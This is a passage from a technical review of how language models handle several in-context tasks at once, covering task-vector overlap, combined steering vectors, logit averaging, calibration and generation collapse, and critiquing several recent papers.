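If the tasks' weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the error on the t-th task is (t − 1)/t. This is zero on the first task, 0.5 on the second and 0.8 on the fifth, whereas always predicting zero would give an error of 1. Increasing the number of demonstrations per task, M, doesn't remove this error, but it does reduce the separate error from estimating each task from a limited sample, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M.

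To measure forgetting, Li, Ding and Hu ask about task t again at the end of the prompt and measure how far the prediction has moved. The change is:

Ŷ − ŷ = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ [c × (sum of S(i) for i ≤ t) + d × (sum of S(i) for i > t)]

S(i) is the sum of task i's inputs multiplied by their outputs, and Γ is a matrix that depends on the inputs' variance and the length of the training prompts. The two coefficients are:

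c = −[(T − t)M + T + 1 − t] / [t(M + 1)(TM + T + 1)]

d = 1 / (TM + T + 1)

Since c is negative and d is positive, the tasks up to t lose weight and the later tasks gain it. The prompt still contains every demonstration, so the model has lost no information about task t, but that information gets a smaller share of the total weight.

The interference error is the average square of this change. When we expand the square, each pair of an earlier and a later task contributes a term proportional to c × d × (the similarity of the two tasks). Because c × d is negative, a later task that resembles an earlier one reduces the error. The paper wrongly explains its theorem as showing that similar later tasks make forgetting worse.

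A prompt with two tasks is enough to check the sign. With many demonstrations, the prediction for the first task moves from x · w(1) to x · [w(1) + w(2)]/2. If both weight vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, the expected squared change is:

‖w(2) − w(1)‖² / 4 = (1 − cos θ) / 2

This value is 0 for identical tasks, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. In the paper's experiments with a small GPT-2 model, earlier tasks likewise lowered the error on later ones when the tasks were similar and raised it when they were not.

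The theory also overstates how fragile early tasks are. For perpendicular tasks of length 1, the forgetting of task t is 1/t − 1/T. In a prompt with five tasks, that is 0.80 for the first task, 0.30 for the second and 0.05 for the fourth. Yet all five tasks have equal weight in the final prediction. The first task's prediction changes most because no other task was interfering with it when the model first answered.

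Li, Ding and Hu also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on prompts with demonstrations of sentiment classification, followed by an equal number of demonstrations of sorting news into four topics. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Demonstrations per task | News topics, alone | News topics, after sentiment | Sentiment, before news | Sentiment, after news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6 | 58.0 | 93.4 | 47.2 |
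| 3 | 70.2 | 63.0 | 93.8 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 94.8 | 49.6 |
| 19 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 92.2 | 53.6 |

With 19 demonstrations of each task, the news task lost nothing and the sentiment task lost 39 points. The paper presents these results as confirmation of the theory, but the theory's equal averaging should hurt both tasks by about the same amount. It can't explain why the most recent task evidently had more influence on the language model's output.

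It is also unclear what kind of errors the model made. Sentiment had only two labels, so an accuracy near 50 per cent could mean that the model was guessing between them or that it often answered with a news topic. A topic would be a reasonable answer if nothing marked the last query as a sentiment question. Counting how often the model gave each kind of label would show which happened.

### Switching between text and images

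Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, tested task switches in four models that accept both text and images. They used three text tasks (classifying film reviews, multiple-choice mathematics and questions about tweets) and three image tasks (two sets of questions about pictures, and writing captions). Each prompt contained one, three or five solved examples and then a query from the same task or a different one. They measured the cost of a switch as:

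100 × (score after a different task − score after the same task) / (score after the same task)

The table shows the average percentage change when the examples and the query used different kinds of input.

| Model | Text to image, 1 example | Text to image, 5 examples | Image to text, 1 example | Image to text, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.7 | −35.5 | +0.9 | −4.5 |
| Gemma-3n | −18.9 | −42.7 | −2.1 | −7.8 |
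| Qwen3-VL | −19.8 | −29.0 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| Pixtral | −12.9 | −19.0 | +0.6 | −3.2 |

Performance dropped far more when models switched from text to images than from images to text. The largest drop reported for GPT-4.1-mini with three examples was 62.6 per cent, when questions about pictures followed mathematics. The drop was 4.8 per cent in the opposite order. Switching between tasks that needed reasoning and tasks that didn't caused no significant extra loss in any model.

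Kawarada and colleagues suggest that a long stretch of text gets a model stuck handling text, so it neglects the image. Their comparison doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, because replacing solved examples of the same task with examples of another task removes helpful information and may also distract the model. Only the distraction counts as interference. Comparing switched prompts with prompts that contain no examples, as an earlier text-only study did, would separate the two effects.

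The wrong answers suggest that the lack of examples from the same task matters a lot. After mathematics examples, GPT-4.1-mini's average answer to one set of picture questions grew from 1.69 to 3.69 words. In one case it replied "Yes, the leaves are large" and was marked down because the expected answer was "yes". The model probably gave longer answers because it no longer had examples showing that one word was required. It is less likely that it was imitating the mathematics examples, since answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short. Scores for image tasks may also depend more on exact wording than scores for multiple-choice questions do, which could account for part of the difference between the two directions.

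### When task vectors overlap

Even if the attention heads gather the right demonstrations, the tasks may interfere once they share a state. Suppose u and v are the vectors for tasks A and B, each with length 1, and their cosine similarity is c. In the average λu + (1 − λ)v, the component along each vector is:

along u: λ + (1 − λ)c

along v: λc + (1 − λ)

The table shows these components when c = 0.4.

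| Weight on A (λ) | Component along u | Component along v |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 0.0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A later layer that responds to the component along v would receive a signal of 0.4 for task B even when the state contains only task A. Features stored in superposition interfere in the same way.

The overlap doesn't destroy any information, though. A layer could recover λ exactly by measuring the state along the vector (u − 0.4v)/0.84, which is perpendicular to v. This measurement is slightly more sensitive to noise because the vector has length 1/√(1 − c²), or about 1.09. At a similarity of 0.95, the length would be 3.2 and noise would be a much bigger problem. A moderate overlap should therefore cause errors only if the later layers fail to correct for it.

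There is some evidence that trained models can still work well when task vectors overlap. The three task vectors that Yan and colleagues found in their small transformers sum to zero by definition, so they cannot all be perpendicular to one another. The models still responded well when the researchers set the vectors' weights by hand.

To calculate a meaningful overlap, researchers first have to subtract whatever all the tasks have in common. Suppose the unprocessed vectors for two tasks are m + u and m + v, where m comes from the shared format of the prompts. If m has length 3, u and v have length 1, and all three are perpendicular, the unprocessed vectors have a cosine similarity of 9/10. Yet the parts that distinguish the tasks don't overlap at all. Averaging the two vectors gives:

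λ(m + u) + (1 − λ)(m + v) = m + λu + (1 − λ)v

The shared part stays the same whatever λ is, so it says nothing about the balance between the tasks.

The cosine between task vectors also depends on which average is subtracted. If a study has only two tasks and subtracts their average from each, the resulting vectors always point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. With three equally distinct tasks the cosine is −0.5, and with 20 it is about −0.05. A cosine such as 0.4 is therefore informative only if the average comes from many tasks.

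### Steering vectors that are added together

Overlap has been easier to study in the related case of steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction that represents a trait of the model's writing, such as conciseness. Researchers usually compute the vector by subtracting the model's average state without the trait from its average state with the trait, then add the vector to the model's states while it writes.

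Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured the cosine similarity between vectors for writing traits in a middle layer of Llama-3.2-3B. It was −0.45 for concise and expert writing, and 0.46 for casual and empathetic writing. If two vectors have length 1 and cosine c, their sum has a component of 1 + c along each of them. This component is 0.55 for the first pair, so the two traits partly cancel, and 1.46 for the second, which may push both traits too far.

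The vectors also differ in length. Among a separate set of personality traits, the longest vector was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. For example, if a vector of length 1 is added to one of length 2.8 and their cosine is −0.45, the sum's component along the shorter vector is 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26. The sum would therefore not push the model towards the weaker trait, even though it includes that trait's vector.

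Ghasemi and colleagues had a language model score each trait from 0 to 10. They summarised the improvement as a geometric mean across traits, which they made negative if any trait failed to improve. The table shows this mean when they simply added the steering vectors.

| Model | Traits tested | 1 vector | 2 vectors | 3 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tone | 2.52 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
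| Llama-3.2-3B | Personality | 2.30 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Tone | 3.31 | 1.18 | −0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Personality | 2.84 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tone | 2.54 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Personality | 1.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gain fell sharply in every row with the addition of a second vector. Part of the fall comes from the measure, which becomes stricter as more traits have to improve together. The paper's own method, which rotates the state towards a combined target, did better in most cases. Its gain was 2.32 with two personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B. But this method also acts at every layer and only on tokens that lack a trait, so its success does not prove that overlap was the main problem with adding vectors.

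A more direct test is to remove the overlap between the vectors before adding them. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tried this in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* by making the second of two style vectors perpendicular to the first. Compared with using one vector at a time, the traits' average score still fell by 28.5 points out of 100 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 15.7 in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Across all the methods they tried for combining the vectors, the loss ranged from 16 to 40 points.

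These losses suggest that overlap is not the only cause, but the test is incomplete. When two traits worked best at different layers, the researchers applied each vector at its best layer without making the two perpendicular. The combined vectors may also have been too strong, because the writing became much less coherent, with average coherence scores of 37 and 56 out of 100 in the two models.

That problem may be less serious in a mixed prompt. Each attention head's weights sum to one, which limits how much the head can add to the state however many tasks there are. Adding steering vectors has no built-in limit of this kind. Steering vectors also represent styles that can coexist in one text, whereas the tasks in a mixed prompt may require different words in the same place. Evidence about steering vectors is therefore a reason to check whether in-context tasks overlap, but it does not show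 that overlap harms them.

### From one vector to an answer

As the example of "Rome" and "Italian" showed, averaging logits does not average probabilities. Suppose, for simplicity, that the logits depend linearly on the task vector. Under task A, answer a has a logit of 10 and answer b has 0. Under task B, these are reversed. If the weight on A is 0.6, averaging the vectors gives a logit of 6 for a and 4 for b, so a gets about 88 per cent of the probability, whereas averaging the probabilities would give it about 60 per cent.

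The example now includes a third answer, c, with a logit of 8 under both tasks. This answer is wrong for both tasks but ranks second in each. The table shows the percentages for a, b and c.

| Weight on A | Averaging logits: a / b / c | Averaging probabilities: a / b / c |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88.1 / 0.0 / 11.9 | 88.1 / 0.0 / 11.9 |
| 0.8 | 49.9 / 0.1 / 49.9 | 70.5 / 17.6 / 11.9 |
| 0.6 | 11.7 / 1.6 / 86.7 | 52.8 / 35.2 / 11.9 |
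| 0.5 | 4.5 / 4.5 / 90.9 | 44.0 / 44.0 / 11.9 |

At equal weights, answer c gets 91 per cent of the probability, although it gets only 12 per cent under either task alone. Averaging logits raises each task's probabilities to the power of that task's weight, then multiplies them together. An answer therefore scores well if it is fairly probable under both tasks, and badly if its probability under either one is close to zero. The right answer to one task often has almost no probability under the other.

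This may be why Xiong and colleagues got more irrelevant answers from patched averages than from real mixed prompts. The numbers here are only illustrative and make the effect unusually strong. In the experiment with German and Italian translations, the two correct answers were usually still more probable than any compromise answer. Averaged logits also can't explain by themselves why real mixed prompts did better, since the states from those prompts pass through the same later layers.

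To mix probabilities correctly, a model has to compute each task's probabilities separately, average them using the task weights, and then take logarithms to produce the logits. For a 60–40 split between two answers, the logits should differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, instead of the 2 that the earlier averaging produced. The two extra layers in the proof by Yan and colleagues do this, but they need a separate unit for every pair of task and token. That is feasible with three tasks and six symbols, but a real vocabulary would require a very large number of units, so a large language model would probably need an approximation that uses fewer.

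The model's output layer imposes another limit. Each token's logit measures how well the final state matches a fixed vector for that token. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if the states have too few dimensions for the variety of distributions in a language, the model must get the probabilities wrong in some context. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) discusses a related problem with words whose vectors are similar or regularly spaced, such as "king", "queen", "man" and "woman".

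If the vectors for these four words form an exact parallelogram, the logits for "queen" and "man" add up to the same number as those for "king" and "woman". The probabilities must then satisfy:

P(queen) × P(man) = P(king) × P(woman)

In a mixed prompt, one task might change a person's sex while the other removes their royal rank. For the query "king", the right answers are then "queen" and "man". If the model gives each of them the same probability p, "king" and "woman" must have a combined probability of at least 2p. Neither right answer can therefore get more than 25 per cent, however well the earlier layers have represented the two tasks. Applying both tasks in turn gives "woman", so that answer could be mistaken for evidence of chaining when it is only a side effect of the geometry.

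Real word vectors form parallelograms only approximately, so the limit is less strict in practice. The limit also applies to every final state, including those from real mixed prompts, so it cannot explain why patched averages produce more irrelevant answers.

### Causal evidence and conjecture

Rød and colleagues provide good causal evidence that interference arises from the prompt itself, because they controlled the number of outdated examples and observed the effect on the error. For the attention heads, the best evidence comes from two interventions. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* patched query and key vectors, which changed which demonstrations the heads attended to most. Jiao and colleagues disabled a few heads and improved performance on conflicting demonstrations. Their result is more direct, because removing part of the model reduced the interference.

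Experimenters have also shown that later layers act on the combined state. In Hendel and colleagues' conflict experiment, a patched vector mostly overrode the demonstrations in the prompt. Yan and colleagues controlled the balance between tasks in small models by changing the weights. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports patching experiments in which predictions followed the task probabilities implied by the task vector alone. These results show that a bad mixture in the state could cause bad answers, but they don't show that overlapping vectors produce such a mixture.

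The roles of overlap and averaged logits in interference between in-context tasks are still conjecture. To test overlap, researchers could choose pairs of tasks that a model does equally well separately, but that differ in how similar their two vectors are after removing the part all task vectors share. If overlap matters, patching in the equally weighted average of a pair's vectors should produce more wrong answers when those vectors are more similar.

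Researchers could make a more specific prediction about which irrelevant answers should become more common at the midpoint by recording the logits for each task's vector alone and averaging them. If patching in the average of the vectors produces different wrong answers, the problem must arise from something other than the averaging of logits.

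## How many tasks a model can carry at once

A model that splits its probability among the answers to several tasks can be hedging because the prompt doesn't settle which one to do, and still be doing them all in parallel. A forward pass involves no random choices, so the model can favour the right answers to two tasks only if it has computed something about both.

A model that assigns probability to the answers of several tasks at once may not have computed each answer in full. When Llama-3 70B assigned probability to the sum of 91 and 83 in numerals, English, French and Spanish, all four answers depended on the same sum. The model could have added once and left only the output format undecided. It also needed only the first token of each answer at that point. Starting "one hundred and seventy-four" with "one" requires only a rough estimate of the sum, and the model can compute the rest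 in later passes. Assigning probability to both "Rome" and "Europe" as answers to "Italy" is better evidence of parallel computation, because the two answers require different facts.

### A transformer built to do K tasks in parallel

Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can do K tasks in parallel if it has K attention heads in each layer. They choose the weights by hand so that the model works as follows:

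1. An attention head copies a marker from each "=" to the token after it, so that later layers can tell which tokens are demonstrated answers.
2. The model does every task on every demonstration. For task i, it computes gᵢ(x) from the input x, moves the result to the position of the demonstrated answer y, and subtracts y.
3. It adds up the absolute differences to get a distance z, then computes ReLU(1 − Cz). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and C is a large constant. The result is 1 if task i gives exactly the demonstrated answer and 0 if it misses by 1/C or more.
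4. An attention head averages these results over the demonstrations, which gives pᵢ, the share of demonstrations that fit task i.
5. The model does every task on the query and multiplies each result by a weight that depends on pᵢ.

Suppose the model can double and square numbers, and the prompt is "3 → 6, 4 → 16, 5 → 10, 7 →". The table shows the distance for each demonstration.

| Task | 3 → 6 | 4 → 16 | 5 → 10 | Share of demonstrations | Answer for 7 |
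|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2/3 | 14 |
| Squaring | 3 | 0 | 15 | 1/3 | 49 |

The model does the tasks fully in parallel, because it computes both 14 and 49 before it weights them. It also does both tasks on every demonstration to identify them. The shares together form a vector, which Xiong and colleagues call a task identifier. As long as each demonstration fits only one task, the identifier for a mixed prompt is a weighted average of the identifiers for single-task prompts. The construction agrees with the weighted-average account only because Xiong and colleagues designed it that way.

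The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but Xiong and colleagues note that training may not find them. Their small GPT-2 model, which learned eight or ten tasks, had enough layers and heads for this scheme (12 layers with 12 heads each), but they did not report looking for it there. The function vectors of Todd and colleagues suggest that language models use fewer heads than this scheme requires, since ten heads in GPT-J were enough to carry information about dozens of tasks.

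Two details of the proof affect how many tasks would fit. The theorem states that the width of the residual stream grows in proportion to d + log(mn), where d is the size of the input vectors, m is the number of demonstrations and n is the length of each one. The number of tasks does not appear in this expression. But the construction gives each task its own block of that size and stacks the blocks, so the total width is proportional to:

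K × (d + log(mn))

Doubling the number of tasks therefore doubles both the width and the number of heads. Separate blocks keep the tasks from interfering with one another. A trained model could fit more tasks into the same width by storing them in overlapping directions, as in feature superposition, but this would cause some interference.

The other detail is the weight in step 5. Xiong and colleagues approximate multiplication by p with this expression:

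weight = 1 / (1 + e^(1−2p))

| Share of demonstrations, p | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The approximation is good near one half but poor at the ends of the range, where a task with no demonstrations still has a weight of 0.27. Suppose the model knows eight tasks and the prompt divides its demonstrations equally between two of them. After the weights are rescaled to sum to one, those two tasks together have only 38 per cent of the weight, and the six absent tasks have the rest. Xiong and colleagues mention that extra ReLUs would make the multiplication more accurate, but leave them out for brevity. The flaw is therefore in the simplified construction, and transformers in general don't have to share it. The proof also covers only a weighted sum of answers, not the softmax that would turn scores into probabilities.

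### Six number tasks at five model sizes

To measure how many tasks real models can handle, Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 60 demonstrations of six tasks: copying a two-digit number, negating it, adding 1, subtracting 1, doubling it and squaring it. For the query "37 →", the correct answers are 37, −37, 38, 36, 74 and 1369.

They used three mixtures, with 100 prompts for each:

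- ten demonstrations of every task
- 30 demonstrations of adding 1 and six of each other task
- 15 and five demonstrations of alternate tasks

The measure of capacity, r, is the number of tasks whose correct answers are among the model's K most probable outputs. With six tasks, r is 6 if the six most probable outputs are the six correct answers. Average r rose with model size in all three mixtures, except that in the mixture dominated by adding 1, the model with 4 billion parameters scored slightly lower than the one with 1.8 billion.

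A model can have a high r even if it divides its probability unevenly. If one correct answer has 95 per cent and the other five have 1 per cent each, r is still 6.

A model could produce some of the answers without inferring the tasks. For example, a model that favours numbers close to the query would put 36, 37 and 38 near the top and score 3. Researchers could check for this by removing all the demonstrations of one task and seeing whether its answer stays in the top six.

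The increase with size may also come mostly from larger models being better at the individual tasks. Squaring 37 without writing out steps is hard, and a model that cannot do it when it is the only task will not produce 1369 in a mixed prompt either. If larger models are better at squaring, r will rise even if their capacity for doing tasks together is the same.

A fairer measure would compare the mixed prompt with prompts for each task alone. In the formula from earlier, where w(t) is the weight on task t and q(t) is the model's accuracy on it, the total probability of correct answers is:

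C = Σ w(t) × q(t), summed over the tasks

This is a weighted average of the single-task accuracies, so changing the weights alone cannot push C below the lowest of them. If C falls below that level as researchers add tasks, the tasks must be interfering with one another. On the addition prompt, C was about 98 per cent with four tasks, so interference can have lowered it only slightly. But the tasks on that prompt need mostly the same calculations. The six number tasks would be a better test, because doubling and squaring need different ones.

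None of these experiments found a maximum number of tasks. Xiong and colleagues put at most six tasks in one prompt, and did not add tasks one at a time until performance broke down.

### How good the calibration is

Xiong and colleagues also measured how far the models' probabilities were from the mixing proportions, using a KL divergence:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(i) ln[P(i) / D(i)], summed over the tasks

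P(i) is the model's probability for the correct answer to task i, and D(i) is that task's mixing proportion. If the model gives no probability to wrong answers, the divergence is zero when P and D match. For an equal mixture of K tasks, the divergence reaches its maximum of ln K, or 1.79 for six tasks, when one task has all the probability.

The divergence was lower in the larger models. Xiong and colleagues describe the values for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models as small and conclude that larger models are better calibrated. They give the values only in a plot, from which one critic reads the lowest value for the equal mixture as about 1.5 and argues that this is poor calibration. That reading is approximate, but if it is roughly right, the criticism is justified.

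The critic computed the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(D‖P), which gives different numbers for the same probabilities. The table shows the divergence in both directions for some possible outputs when six tasks are equally common.

| Probabilities of the six correct answers | KL(P‖D), as in the paper | KL(D‖P), as in the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, and five at 1% | 1.51 | 2.05 |
| 90%, and five at 2% | 1.31 | 1.49 |
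| Three at about 33%, and three at 0.4% | 0.63 | 1.52 |
| Five at about 20%, and one at 0.001% | 0.18 | 1.47 |
| Two at 30%, and four at 10% | 0.15 | 0.14 |

If the divergence is computed in the critic's direction, a value of 1.5 is compatible with a nearly equal split among five tasks, because a single neglected task raises the divergence a lot. In the paper's direction, if the six probabilities sum to one, the same value means that one task has between about 91 and 95 per cent. The correct direction therefore makes the criticism stronger. Base-2 logarithms would weaken it somewhat, since 1.5 would then correspond to about 82 per cent on one task if the others share the rest equally, but that is still far from one sixth.

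However, the reading of 1.5 is open to doubt, because Xiong and colleagues report that each model's divergence varied little among the three mixtures. In the mixture where half the demonstrations add 1, a model that always added 1 would have a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69. To reach 1.5, it would have to give at least 80 per cent of its probability to tasks that each have a tenth of the demonstrations. A strong preference for one of those tasks, such as copying the number, could have this effect, but the divergence would then vary more between mixtures. If the model gave copying 95 per cent of its probability in every mixture, its divergence would be 1.5 in the equal mixture and 2.0 in the mixture where half the demonstrations add 1.

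Wrong answers make the values harder to interpret. In an example, Xiong and colleagues set D to zero for every output that is not a correct answer to one of the tasks. Taken literally, the formula then gives infinity if any wrong answer has any probability, so their calculation must treat those outputs in some other way. If it leaves them out without rescaling the rest, errors can make a model look better. For example, a model that gives each of the six correct answers 5 per cent and puts the other 70 per cent on wrong answers would score:

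0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.36

This is lower than the score for perfect calibration, which is zero.

Llama-3 70B does much better on the same measure with the addition prompt. Its four probabilities of about 52, 13, 11 and 22 per cent give a divergence of 0.18, or 0.20 after rescaling, compared with a maximum of 1.39 for four tasks. This is only one prompt, and the model is five times as large as the largest in the Qwen-1.5 test, but it shows that a model can come much closer to an even split than a divergence of 1.5 suggests.

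The reported divergence is an average over prompts, so it also cannot distinguish a model that gives the same task the highest probability in every prompt from one whose top task changes with the prompt. Suppose each of the six tasks gets 95 per cent of the probability in one sixth of the prompts. The probabilities averaged over all the prompts would be equal, but the divergence in each prompt would still be about 1.5. Such a model would switch between tasks from prompt to prompt and do little in parallel within any of them.

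### Computing several answers and delivering one

Even a perfectly calibrated model outputs only one answer at a time. After the first token, models tend to stay with a single task. Xiong and colleagues regard this tendency, called generation collapse, as the main obstacle to practical uses of task superposition.

The same critic objects that a calibrated model would not collapse. The argument is about a run of successive queries, where each answer becomes another demonstration in the prompt. Suppose the prompt starts with A₀ demonstrations of task A and B₀ of task B. When it contains n(A) and n(B) demonstrations, a calibrated model does task A with probability:

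n(A) / [n(A) + n(B)]

Whichever task it does then gains one demonstration. Mathematicians know this process as a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Task A's share of the demonstrations eventually settles at a value x, which varies from run to run with a probability density proportional to:

x^(A₀−1) × (1 − x)^(B₀−1)

With 20 demonstrations of each task at the start, task A's final share is between about 35 and 65 per cent in 95 per cent of runs. With only one of each, every final share is equally likely. Both tasks keep some share in either case.

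The mathematics is right, but it probably applies to a different claim from the one Xiong and colleagues make. They describe what happens after the first token and call for decoding methods that keep several tasks going throughout generation, which suggests that they mean the later tokens of one answer. If a model has started its answer with "cent", the French for "hundred", the only sensible continuation is in French, so even a perfectly calibrated model would collapse to one task.

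The collapse can also happen in stages. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time and divides its probability equally among the six number tasks. For the query "37 →", the first digit is "3" with probability one half, because three of the tasks give 36, 37 and 38. Writing "3" rules out the other three tasks, and the next digit is then "6", "7" or "8" with equal probability.

The urn argument is still useful as a prediction about successive queries, which Xiong and colleagues did not test. Over such queries, a real model could collapse onto one task for reasons the argument excludes. If its response to the mixing proportions is S-shaped, so that a task with 60 per cent of the demonstrations gets 70 per cent of the answers, the majority will tend to grow with each answer. A bias towards one task, like GPT-3.5's preference for capital cities, would also make that task more common over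 time. If the model always outputs its most probable answer instead of sampling, it will collapse even if it is perfectly calibrated, because 11 demonstrations against nine are enough for task A to be chosen every time.

A user could get the answers to all the tasks by sampling repeatedly from the same prompt. If each of six tasks has a probability of one sixth, this takes 14.7 samples on average. If one task has a probability of 95 per cent and the other five have 1 per cent each, it takes about 228. Poor calibration therefore increases the number of samples needed to recover answers that the model has, in some sense, already computed. A program could instead continue each of the most probable first tokens separately, but every continuation needs its own forward passes, so the tasks no longer run in parallel.

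Xiong and colleagues point to an existing method, superposed decoding, as a possible way round this. It feeds the model a blend of several tokens' embeddings and extends several streams of text in each pass. In *Reasoning in Superposition*, Xiong, Garg and colleagues later trained a model to take in such blends and output several tokens at once, and they report that it used about 40 per cent fewer reasoning tokens. Their model needed special training and an added module for predicting several tokens, so the result does not show what ordinary models do with a mixed prompt. Researchers can also prompt a model for several outputs in turn, as Li and colleagues did, but the model then has a separate pass for each one.

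### Two unrelated jobs

A model can do well on a mixed prompt by answering any one of the tasks, but when it has to do two unrelated jobs, it fails if it neglects either. The dual-task studies mentioned at the start give some idea of how much a second job reduces performance, although neither measured task vectors.

In Dai and Fan's counting tests, accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent up to a certain length, the model's counting capacity, and then collapsed within a narrow range of lengths. The median capacity across 205 models was 50 items, and claude-sonnet-5's was 89.

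The second job was to apply a rule to a row of cells, apply a rule to a grid, or follow a chain of pointers. Dai and Fan set the two rule tasks at 60 per cent of what the model could manage when it did only that task. The controls were a reading question and a grid with its answer already printed. With these, counting capacity was 0.90 to 1.03 times its usual value. Dai and Fan ran every condition five times in two models.

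Only one of the six combinations of job and model, the pointer chain in claude-sonnet-5, clearly lowered capacity more than the controls did. The drop to 0.67 of the usual value appeared in all five runs and would reduce a capacity of 89 items to about 60. The weaker result in gemini-3.7-flash (0.81, with the grid rule) differed from counting alone at p = 0.03, but with six combinations, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about one time in six.

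These measurements are noisy. Over five runs with the row rule, capacity averaged 8 per cent above its usual value in one model and 8 per cent below in the other, although single runs had shown apparent drops of 36 and 28 per cent respectively. Changing the format can also affect capacity more than adding a job does. One leading model could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs.

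Measuring only counting can miss poor performance on the other task. When claude-sonnet-5 had to apply the grid rule, its counting capacity stayed at 0.89, within the noise of the controls, but it got the grid right only 65 per cent of the time. It may have maintained its counting by doing worse on the grid. A test of shared capacity should therefore score both tasks and compare each with the same task done alone.

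The next table shows how all three side tasks in the study by Gupta and colleagues affected average percentage accuracy on the main question, with 200 questions of each kind.

| Main question | No side task | Remembering words | Counting a keyword | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 88.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| Chains of facts | 97.2 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Analogies | 45.0 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 38.6 |

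Most of the losses are modest. By comparison, shuffling the steps of the word problems with those of other problems in the prompt lowered accuracy from 89.5 to 55.1 per cent, without any side task. The side tasks may do more harm than these losses show, because Gupta and colleagues scored only the main question, and a model could have kept its accuracy by neglecting the side task. On the other hand, some of the loss may come from the longer prompts.

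The study's analogy questions are closer to a mixed prompt. In these, the model had to infer a hidden rule for adding symbols to pairs of words, such as a country and its capital. When the prompt also contained other analogies, each one supplied examples of a different rule. As Gupta and colleagues added more of these, accuracy fell faster than on the other kinds of question. It fell further when the extra analogies used the same relation between words but a different rule for the symbols. Similar distractors did not cause this further drop on the chains of facts, where the names in the question identified the right chain. This suggests that the number of tasks in a prompt matters less than whether the query makes clear which one applies.

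Neither study shows where inside the model the drop in performance arises. Dai and Fan examined internal states in six open models to find out how they count, but they ran the two-job experiment on models whose weights are not public. Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on their models' activations that detected almost perfectly whether a prompt contained a side task. This shows that the side task affects the activations, as expected when the text differs, but not that it uses capacity the main task needs.

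The models in the second study are open, so researchers could run a direct test. They could extract one task vector for an analogy rule from prompts that include the word-memory task and another from prompts that don't, then patch each into the same bare query. If both vectors worked equally well, the 6.5-point loss on analogies would have to arise somewhere other than in the task vector. If the vector from prompts with the word-memory task worked less well, that task would be interfering with how the model represents the analogy rule.
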